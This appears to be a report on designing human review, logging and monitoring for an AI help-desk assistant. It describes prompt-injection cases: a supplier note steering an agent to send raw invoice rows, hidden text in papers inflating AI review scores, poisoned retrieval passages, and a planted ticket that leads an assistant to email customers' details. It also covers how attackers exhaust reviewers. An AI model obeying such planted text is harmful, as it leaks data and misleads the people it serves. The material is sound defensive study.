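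In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

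Knowing about the danger didn't make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how they reviewed. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. These findings give little support for warning staff about attacks as a way to fix approval fatigue.

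Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without looking closely. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

Both surveys relied on volunteers to describe their own behaviour, and neither counted the dangerous actions that got past review. They weaken the objection that only indifferent testers click without reading, but they do not confirm the 13.6% figure.

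### When people understand what they are approving

Even professionals can find shell commands hard to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry with plain-language requests that stated the amount, recipient or data involved. Each person supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a day. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

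People who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and still allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They did over four times as well as Anthropic's testers, but that could be because their session was short, the wording was clear, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave them reason to stay alert.

Also, not every approval in this experiment was an error. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other actions. Seven people let the assistant announce publicly that the user was away from home, which is harder to defend.

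A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had selected for human approval. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to them, and the number of prompts fell from 18 to 10. The reviewers could overrule the model, and they let 46.1% of the unrequested actions go ahead, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Chance could explain that difference, but there is no sign that fewer prompts improved the decisions.

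A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could allow such actions, forbid them or be asked each time, and they chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked only 39.6% overall. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

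Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a manager cannot judge a review process by asking reviewers whether they feel in charge. The study was a simulation with no real money or data, and no attacker tried to make a harmful request look useful.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Research on automation bias began long before language models, in fields such as aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that the bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. A help-desk reviewer who approves a refund because a detector wrongly marked it safe makes an error of commission. A reviewer who stops looking for anything the detector has not flagged is prone to errors of omission.

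The effect is well documented in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. The effort required to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. At many help desks, a reviewer can approve a proposed reply with one click but has to write a new one to reject it.

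These results may not apply to experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence gave experts a task from their own field, and three others that did the same found only weak evidence of bias. This supports the objection to Anthropic's experiment, whose testers, like the paid online workers, had little reason to care about the result.

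People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants identified something, received advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both, participants rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. For a company that lets staff overrule a detector, rejecting correct advice may be the more dangerous error, because that advice could be a warning about an attack.

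### Security analysts and false alarms

Even security analysts, who examine alerts for a living, can find it hard to stay attentive when real threats are rare. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, often have false alarm rates above 95%. Earlier research had found that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent. The paper also notes that few quantitative experiments on analysts exist, and it offers a simulation for running more.

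In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), one group judged simulated alarms of which 50% were false, and another judged alarms of which 86% were false. The experiment tested how the false alarm rate affected the number of attacks people found, the share of the alarms they confirmed that were real, and the time they took. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, found a tendency to treat false alarms as real. They link it to the profession's emphasis on catching every attack, even if analysts pass on many harmless alarms as a result.

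Claude Code's users do the opposite, probably because excessive caution affects the two groups differently. An analyst who escalates a false alarm has followed the rules of the job, while a developer who refuses a safe command has interrupted their own work. A help-desk reviewer with a target for tickets closed per hour is in a position closer to the developer's.

Leaning towards refusal also does harm. If 2 of the day's 2,000 proposals are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses 10% of the safe ones to catch those two will turn down about 200 legitimate customers. Software can help by displaying a confidence level for each alarm, but *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds little research on how such displays change analysts' decisions, especially when one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other.

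### Where the case for review still stands

The evidence is strongest against the easiest kind of review to add to an agent, a prompt asking someone to approve each action. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concludes that such approvals are not reliable as a main safeguard and that companies should build firm limits into their systems instead. It also summarises earlier Anthropic data that suggest another way to supervise, as experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. They switch on automatic approval for everything in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

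| Kind of review | What the evidence shows | Effect on the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single technical actions during other work | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and fewer in long sessions | Much weaker, especially behind a good classifier |
| Deciding whether to overrule a detector | In Yan's simulation, people approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions that a model had referred to them | Weaker, though the actions were mostly minor |
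| Approving a whole plan | Users reject 39% of plans, for unknown reasons | Untested against harmful plans |
| Watching an agent and interrupting it | Experienced users do this more often | Untested as a defence, and too late for an action that takes a second and cannot be undone |
| Checking whether an answer is true | Experiments in medicine and data labelling show that people often accept errors | Weaker for a quick read, untested for a check against an independent source |
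| Investigating a few high-stakes actions with time and authority | Anthropic recommends it, and studies of experts find less automation bias | Untested for attacks on agents |

Requiring a person to approve all 2,000 help desk actions would probably add very little to what code and a classifier already do, and it could do harm if managers loosened the other controls because someone was checking. The company can reasonably drop approval of small refunds, which it has already capped. Human review is easier to justify for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious and code cannot recognise it, such as advice about a swollen battery or an email to thousands of customers. Its value there depends on what reviewers can find out when they have time to investigate. Reviewers in these studies did not have that time, so the company would have to measure the benefit itself.

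## Setting up a review process that catches attacks

A company that keeps human review for its most serious decisions has to decide what reviewers check, when they check it, and what information they see. These choices can matter as much as how careful the reviewers are, because even a diligent reviewer can't object to something they aren't shown.

### Choosing what to review

| What a person reviews | When | What the review can catch | Failure it invites |
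|---|---|---|---|
| A new source or document | Before it enters the index | A false policy, before it affects any answer | A well-written forgery passes, and later edits go unchecked |
| An answer | Before the customer sees it | False or dangerous advice | The reviewer relies on the same planted document as the model |
| A plan | Before the agent starts work | A wrong goal or an unnecessary step | Text that the agent reads later changes the result |
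| An action | Just before code carries it out | A wrong recipient, amount or item | Every step looks harmless by itself, and there are too many to read |

Checking a new document is efficient because one review protects every later answer that uses it. But this check can't cover live conversations, because a customer's message goes straight into the prompt.

An employee can also approve several steps at once by approving a plan. They can quickly see whether a plan to send a manual includes a refund that nobody requested. But the plan doesn't contain the text the agent will read or write later, so the employee can't tell whether the customer will receive the right manual.

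Single actions are the most precise unit to review, but the reason to refuse one may lie several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

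Reviewers should therefore check the whole effect of an action at the last moment before it becomes hard to reverse. For a recall notice, they should check the finished email together with its list of recipients. If one person approves the wording and another later approves the list, neither has approved the complete mailing. For battery advice, they should check the complete answer, because there is no later action to check.

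### How much people can review

If people spent one minute reviewing each of the assistant's 2,000 daily actions, they would need 33 hours a day. If fixed rules settle 1,900 of them, people can spend three minutes on each of the other 100 and finish in five hours.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends a similar division. Automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions, and people review actions that are irreversible, unusual, high in impact or directed outside the organisation. At the help desk, the rules should sort actions by facts that an attacker can't falsify, such as the refund amount or the number of recipients. If the model assigns the risk level itself, planted text can cause it to label a dangerous action as routine.

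Sending more actions to a person can make the system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. In a simulation with 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw all 125, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw 64% of them. Both figures are high because the software that scored the actions was poor at recognising danger.

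This result follows from the assumed decline, which Turan did not fit to data from real people, but the assumption illustrates how long queues could affect review. If this reviewer took all 100 of the help desk's actions in a row, they would average about 56% reliability. Four such reviewers with 25 actions each would miss nothing. Real people make mistakes even when fresh, but the comparison is a reason to split the queue into short shifts.

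An attacker can also tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the rules sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when they sent 26%. With about 100 harmless actions, the rules that sent 26% began to fail too. The help desk could limit how many reviews one customer's requests can trigger in a day, and treat a sudden rush of requests as suspicious in itself.

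Reviewers who get too many requests may also stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval.

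### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if

probability of an attack × detection rate × loss prevented > cost of the reviewer's time + expected cost of wrongful refusals

The probability must be the chance that an attack remains after the other controls have run, and the detection rate must be the reviewer's rate on those remaining attacks. That rate can be much lower than the reviewer's overall rate, as it was for Anthropic's testers on the commands that the classifier had missed.

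Suppose one routine action in 1,000 is an attack that would cost $5,000, and a quick check catches 13.6% of such attacks, the detection rate in Anthropic's tester study. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000 = $0.68 per review. For an action carefully selected for review, the chance of an attack might be one in 50 and the detection rate 50%, which gives 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50. All inputs except the 13.6% are illustrative.

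If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, the quick check costs $1 and a three-minute check costs $3. Participants in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests, so 10% is a reasonable rate to assume. If each wrongful refusal costs $20 in staff time and lost goodwill, this adds about $2 to the cost of either check.

| Detection rate | Benefit of reviewing a routine action | Benefit of reviewing a selected action |
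|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $50.00 |
| 13.6% | $0.68 | $13.60 |
| 5% | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| Total cost of the review | $3.00 | $4.96 |

On these figures, reviewing routine actions loses money even if reviewers catch half the attacks. Reviewing the selected actions is still worthwhile if they catch 13.6% of attacks, but only breaks even at 5%, roughly the rate Anthropic's testers reached after 50 prompts.

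The answer depends just as much on how common attacks are. If one in 50 of the 100 actions selected each day were an attack, there would be 730 attacks a year. The earlier estimate for the help desk was about 41 successful attacks a year. Even if all 41 were among the 36,500 actions selected each year, only one in 890 would be an attack, and a reviewer who caught half of them would prevent an average loss of $2.81 per review. Review would then pay for itself only if an attack cost more than about $8,900. That would be hard to justify for a $500 refund, but easy for an email that could leak the customer database.

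A reviewer who looks for attacks will also notice some honest mistakes, so the company should count catching those as part of the benefit. It should recalculate once it has measured its own detection rate.

### Choosing and training reviewers

The best reviewer is usually the person who can check whether the proposal is correct, such as a technician for advice about a swollen battery. The employee who gave the assistant a task is well placed to notice if it did something else, because they know what they meant. A customer should never be the only person who approves their own refund.

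Reviewers also need written criteria, because people may disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer and label the 125 actions in each role. The cautious version marked 45 actions as safe, and the pragmatic one marked 87. Human reviewers may differ more or less than these imitations, but a rule such as "refuse any recipient who is not on the account" makes decisions depend less on the reviewer's temperament.

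A person who reviews AI output for months may become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were apparently not becoming more lenient in general.

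The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, so its data can't show whether they did. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone inspect long runs of approvals, but they did not test either measure. Rotation would spread the experience among more people, though each would still accumulate it eventually. It also has a drawback at the help desk, where someone who has reviewed battery advice for a year probably knows the products better than a newcomer.

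A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. If each catches half the attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. With the illustrative figures for selected actions, the second reviewer prevents another $25 of losses per action for about $5. If both find the same attacks convincing and the second catches only 5% of what the first missed, the benefit falls to $2.50. The EU's rule that two people must verify a face-recognition match is a legal precedent for double review, but not evidence of how many errors the second person catches.

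The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's verdict. Reviewers can also decide before seeing the model's answer. For a disputed refund, the software could show the order and the customer's message, ask the reviewer for an amount, and only then reveal what the model proposed. The evidence for this order comes from experiments in medicine and data labelling, where people often accept a machine's wrong suggestion. Those experiments don't establish whether hiding the suggestion would solve the problem for agent approvals. Hiding the suggestion also takes longer, and it won't help if the reviewer relies on the same forged document as the model.

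Training should give reviewers practice at finding attacks, because the surveys of developers gave little reason to think that knowing about incidents is enough. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed task, including which evidence the agent used and where someone could have stepped in. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that reviewers keep their skills. The effects of these two suggestions have not been measured.

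### What the reviewer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the information on the screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The simplest screen described only the next action, and a second added the action's exact details. A third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a short statement, for example that the attached file was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

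| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Restriction and linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because after adjustment the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the summary to 3.8 points more. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had far more reason for suspicion than a reviewer who might see one attack in several hundred actions.

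A summary can create a new risk, because reviewers who trust it may miss what it leaves out. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary. The summaries they saw were correct, but in practice software has to produce them. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the summary screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have produced no warning. The design records what the agent's tools did and never relies on the agent's account. It also reports when evidence is missing, which should prompt a reviewer to investigate.

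For a help-desk email, the screen should show the employee's original request, the final text and recipients, the source of each attachment, and any customer text that influenced the message. It should also describe in ordinary words what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reported problems.

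In the experiment, the median decision with the linked summary took 33 seconds. A three-minute allowance would leave the help-desk reviewer over two minutes to open a document or call a colleague.

### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

A reviewer may read the right document and still miss the attack if the model received different text. For example, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv in July 2025 that contained instructions for AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Most asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. The count is a minimum, because authors could have hidden instructions in the version they submitted to a conference and removed them before posting the paper publicly.

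Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, since every instruction favoured the author. Someone setting a trap could have asked for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper.

Two later studies measured what such instructions can do. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Without a planted instruction, GPT-5 mini gave 54% of the papers a score on the accepting side. This rose to 100% with a sentence that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and fell to 0% with one that asked for low scores. Four of the ten models barely reacted to the praise and often failed to use the conference's rating scale correctly, so the others may have been easier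 to manipulate because they followed instructions well.

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in 100 ICLR submissions and measured how language models rated them out of 10. The most effective fixed instruction raised DeepSeek's average from 7.1 to 9.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.0 to 8.9. GPT-5's rose from 5.7 to at most 7.0. Asking the model to look for planted instructions reduced the effect, but attackers who knew to avoid detection partly got around this. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

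The attack works only if the software that reads the file keeps the hidden text. In Keuper's test, ChatGPT and two programs that extract text from PDF files kept white and tiny text. Software that converted each page to an image before reading it dropped the hidden text, as did Google's Gemini. Zhou and colleagues note that their attack would fail against such image-based reading.

The reviewer needs both the printed page and the extracted text, preferably with the differences marked. An editor who compares an AI-written review with only the printed page would see nothing suspicious and may conclude that the paper simply impressed the model. The extracted text alone would reveal the instruction but not that the author had concealed it, since an instruction quoted openly in a paper about prompt injection would look the same.

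Software can mark hidden text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that extracts a passage from the file, makes an image of the same part of the page, reads the image with character recognition, and lists words that appear only in the extracted text. It found the hidden instruction in all 26 test documents, which used a wide range of hiding methods, and had a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. To save time, the tool examines only passages that resemble phrases on a list of suspicious ones, such as requests for a good review. A false company procedure in a help-desk ticket might not match any of these phrases, so the help desk should run the comparison on the whole text.

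The comparison has to happen while the original file is still available. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text before checking it can discard the colours, positions and other evidence that text was hidden. They used software to generate 29,322 test PDFs, and a detector that used both the document's structure and its text classified about 96% of a balanced test set correctly. Real documents may be harder to classify than generated ones. The help desk should keep each attachment and show it to the reviewer beside the exact text that entered the prompt.

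### When nobody responds

If the 100 selected actions arrive evenly around the clock and one reviewer works an eight-hour day, about 67 will be waiting each morning. Reviewing them takes over three hours. The company has to decide in advance what happens to an action while it waits.

Letting it proceed after a time limit keeps customers happy but turns silence into approval. An attacker could send the request at midnight or flood the queue until the limit passes. Cancelling it is safer for money and data, but then the same flood can block legitimate refunds. The right default depends on which outcome the company can reverse:

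| Action | If nobody responds |
|---|---|
| Refund above the automatic limit | Hold it, tell the customer when to expect a decision, and refer it to a second person |
| Email to thousands of customers | Cancel it when the time limit passes |
| Advice about a swollen battery | Send the official safety warning at once, and hold only the model's own diagnosis |
| Change to a staff document | Keep the old version in use |

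An approval should apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw. If the recipient, amount or attachment changes while the request waits, the software should request a new approval. It should also repeat the permission checks before carrying out a delayed action, because a customer may, for example, have already received a refund by another route.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. This prevents managers from handling a backlog by expecting reviewers to click faster. Reviewers also need the power to pause the assistant and withdraw its access to tools, since refusing one email does little if the assistant keeps proposing others like it.

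Anthropic's auto mode hands control back to a person after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That makes sense when a developer is at the keyboard. An unattended help-desk assistant should stop when it reaches either limit, because repeated blocks may mean that someone is attacking it.

### Planting test cases

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch attacks by adding fake ones to the queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Anthropic did this once with paid testers, and Reid and colleagues recommend doing it regularly. They also suggest reusing real cases by giving experts plenty of time to decide the right answers, then comparing those answers with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

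Suppose the help desk plants two cases a day, or 40 over 20 working days, and the reviewers catch 20. The detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. That is precise enough for the cost calculation, but it is a poor measure of any one reviewer if several share the queue. The cases should vary in technique and include attacks that fooled the company's detector, since reviewers have to catch those. The software must discard each planted action whatever the reviewer decides.

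Planted cases also affect the reviewer performance they are meant to measure. If genuine attacks are rare, most of the attacks reviewers see will be fake. This may keep reviewers alert, but they may also learn to recognise the fakes by their style. Outside testers can help by writing new fakes.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, tested whether reviewers were using language models after agreeing not to. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told a model to include two phrases, chosen at random from 170,000, in its review. The chance of selecting any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing its own paper's pair was strong evidence that the reviewer had used a model.

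The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked each one, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers. The true number of violations could be much higher. Most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the result, and the method was public for nearly the whole review period.

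This test checked whether people did the work themselves but did not measure how well they judged the papers. It is still relevant to the help desk, because a reviewer who pastes each case into a chatbot and copies the verdict is no longer an independent check, and text planted in the case can attack the chatbot too.

Some researchers objected to the method. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes one, Atito, who thinks it puts too much blame on reviewers because they are "the visible point of failure". Shah, who led the ICML effort, calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible". The objection is stronger in a company, where managers set the workload. If reviewers miss most planted cases late in a shift, shorter shifts will probably help more than warnings. Staff should know that the company plants cases, though not which ones,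 and should get an explanation soon after each miss.

### Auditing finished decisions

Planted cases test only attacks that somebody thought of, and they never reach the 1,900 actions that rules decide without human review. Random audits cover both gaps. The help desk could audit ten of those actions a day in an hour, at six minutes each. The auditor should work from the original order, ticket and payment record, because a reviewer's note or the assistant's summary may repeat the error.

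If an audit of 300 actions over a month finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to 19 bad actions a day. An attack that happens once has a 0.5% chance of being in the day's sample, and one repeated 100 times in a day has about a 42% chance of appearing. A random audit is therefore a good way to find a rule that regularly approves the wrong refunds, but it will probably miss a single theft.

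The company can add a targeted sample of large payments, new recipients and long runs of approvals by one reviewer. It should keep the two samples separate when it calculates error rates, because the targeted one will contain more problems than ordinary work. When it finds an error in either sample, it should change the rules that determine which actions people see, then search for earlier cases of the same kind.

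## Monitoring the running system and responding to an attack

Random audits will probably miss a single theft, so the company also has to monitor the assistant while it works. When something goes wrong, staff need to know what the model read, what it did, and who else received an answer drawn from the same text. They can find out only if the software recorded these details at the time.

### What to log and how long to keep it

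David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Reconstructing a particular answer requires a little more logging, because the documents and the model may have changed since it was generated.

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| User and session | Who received the answer, and with what permissions |
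| Retrieved passages, with document number, version and rank | Which texts could have influenced this answer, and which other answers used them |
| Full prompt | Exactly what the model read, including earlier turns and memory notes |
| Model version and settings | Whether rerunning the prompt is a fair comparison |
| Output | What the customer read |
| Tool calls, including failed ones | What the assistant did or tried to do |
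| Approvals | Who allowed an action, and what their screen showed |

Storing the prompts is cheap. If each of 2,000 daily requests uses 35,000 input tokens at about four bytes each, they take up 280 megabytes a day, or roughly 100 gigabytes a year.

Privacy is a bigger problem. The log brings together names, addresses and complaints that permission checks keep apart, so a thief who copies it can read them all without attacking the retriever. If a customer asks the company to erase a ticket, its text may remain in hundreds of logged prompts.

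One compromise is to keep encrypted prompts and outputs for, say, 60 days, readable only by investigators, and to keep a smaller record for a year with document numbers and versions, the model version, tool calls and a customer number. After 60 days, staff could no longer see the prompts or outputs, but they could still list every customer whose answer used a particular document. The smaller record is still personal data, so it also needs protection.

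The assistant must not have permission to alter or delete the log. If investigators use a language model to summarise the log, the attacker's text in it could inject instructions into that model as well.

### Signs of an attack in progress

An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so David C suggests that failed tool calls could reveal its early stages. If the email tool can reply only to the customer who opened a ticket, a planted instruction to write to someone else results in a refused call. Software should count refusals by document as well as by user, because an indirect attack works through innocent users. A ticket that appears in 1% of all prompts but in 30% of those with refused calls deserves investigation.

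A single failure is weak evidence of an attack, since models also make ordinary mistakes. An attacker may have practised on a copy of the system, so a lack of failures does not rule out an attack.

A document that the retriever suddenly returns for many unrelated questions is another warning sign. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called AGGD that searches for such a passage. Retrieval counts are less useful against a passage aimed at one question, because it rarely appears in other searches. Counts can also rise overnight for an honest document, such as a popular post about a faulty batch of chargers.

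The company should watch the cost of each request as well as the daily total. Ten requests that run for 50 steps add only $80 to a normal day's $255, which could be mistaken for a busy day, but each of them costs $8 instead of the usual 13 cents.

A planted passage may lead the model to give a false answer without producing any of these signs, because the model makes no unusual tool call and the query costs the usual amount. The operator will then learn of the false answer only through a detector that examines the passages or a customer complaint.

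### Why most alarms are false

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that checks retrieved passages before the model answers. It calculates which words most strongly push the model towards an answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur in several passages. Five planted passages that all promote a 90-day return period would fit this pattern. With balanced settings, TRACE caught 88.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean searches, averaged over three models and three datasets.

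How many of its alarms would be real depends on how common attacks are. If b is the share of answers that use poisoned passages, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 2 of the help desk's 2,000 daily answers use poisoned passages, so b = 0.001. The first row below uses TRACE's measured rates, and the others show what would happen with fewer false alarms.

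| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 13.2% | 1.8 | 263 | 0.7% |
| 88.1% | 1% | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| 88.1% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |

Even a detector that passes 99% of clean answers produces mostly false alarms, because clean answers outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1. At TRACE's measured rates, a person who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about 13 hours a day to review them all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend TRACE as a first screen before further checks.

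A second sign can narrow the alarms down. A TRACE alarm multiplies the odds of poisoning by 88.1 / 13.2, or about 6.7, which raises them from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 149. Suppose a new customer document outranks the official policy in half of poisoned searches but in only 0.5% of clean ones. This multiplies the odds by another 100, to roughly 2 to 3, so about 40% of answers with both signs are poisoned. Staff would have about two such alarms a day to investigate, but would catch only 44% of the poisoned answers. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent among clean answers, but a burst of honest posts about a new fault could cause both.

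TRACE has other limits. When at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, it flagged 39% of cases, though this test used only 17 questions. It checks for agreement between passages, so Chen and colleagues do not claim that it detects a single planted document. It also needs access to the model's weights, so it does not work with a rented model.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

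Investigating an attack is easier than detecting one, because investigators already know the question and the false answer. But there is little research on repairing a system after an attack. Only 4 of the 135 studies that Xu and colleagues selected deal mainly with defending the document store, a category that includes such repairs.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe a tracing method called RAGOrigin:

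1. It ranks the store's texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model five at a time. It stops when half of the batches so far have failed to reproduce the false answer.
2. It scores each text in those batches on its similarity to the question, on how well a second model can predict the question from it, and on how probable it makes the false answer.
3. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and sorts the texts into two groups. It treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

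If an attacker has planted five passages about a 90-day return period, the first batch reproduces the false answer and the second does not, so the search ends after ten texts. The search goes beyond the original five because more planted passages may rank just below them and move up once staff delete the first ones.

The main experiments used nine attacks on five datasets, with five planted texts per question and 100 successful attacks for each combination. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin labelled 97% to 100% of the texts correctly. Removing the texts it identified reduced the attacks' success rate to at most 1% on every dataset.

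An older method, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), has a language model judge the retrieved texts and repeats the search until none looks poisoned. It did almost as well as RAGOrigin against texts planted to cause false answers. But on the same two datasets it missed 54% to 87% of the texts planted to make the assistant refuse to answer, apparently because instructions in those texts misled the model. RAGOrigin also held up against attacks meant to evade it, though Zhang and colleagues designed those attacks themselves.

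RAGOrigin identifies the texts that led to an answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted them. Its last step always puts some texts in the suspicious group, even when no text was planted. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask the model the same question without any documents, and attribute the error to the model if it makes the same one. This check recognised 97% of the errors that occurred without poisoning. It would probably work less well for private facts. For example, if an outdated staff document gives the wrong return period, the model won't repeat the error without that document, so the document will look planted.

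The method also assumes that users report errors honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as false to get the genuine refund policy deleted, so the researchers recommend that a person verify the result.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, trace a false answer to the exact words that caused it. Their program hides one passage at a time in the logged prompt and reruns the prompt to see whether the false answer disappears. It then does the same with sentences and shorter pieces of text. This works with a rented model but requires a log of the exact prompt.

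The tests covered six models and five attacks. The average overlap between the text the program marked and the planted text ranged from 84% to 97% across the attacks on Natural Questions, and from 67% to 94% on the noisier MS MARCO. These scores cover only answers that matched a planted falsehood. The program could help staff save the useful part of a colleague's document, but if an outsider wrote the false sentence, it is safer to hide the whole text until someone has read it.

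### A poisoned ticket at the help desk

Suppose the planted ticket described earlier, with its false procedure for emailing out customers' details, also gives the return period for chargers as 90 days instead of 30. The company has left a general email tool connected to the employees' assistant. Six days after the ticket enters the index, the assistant emails four customers' details to the attacker. A program that scans sent mail raises an alarm a minute later.

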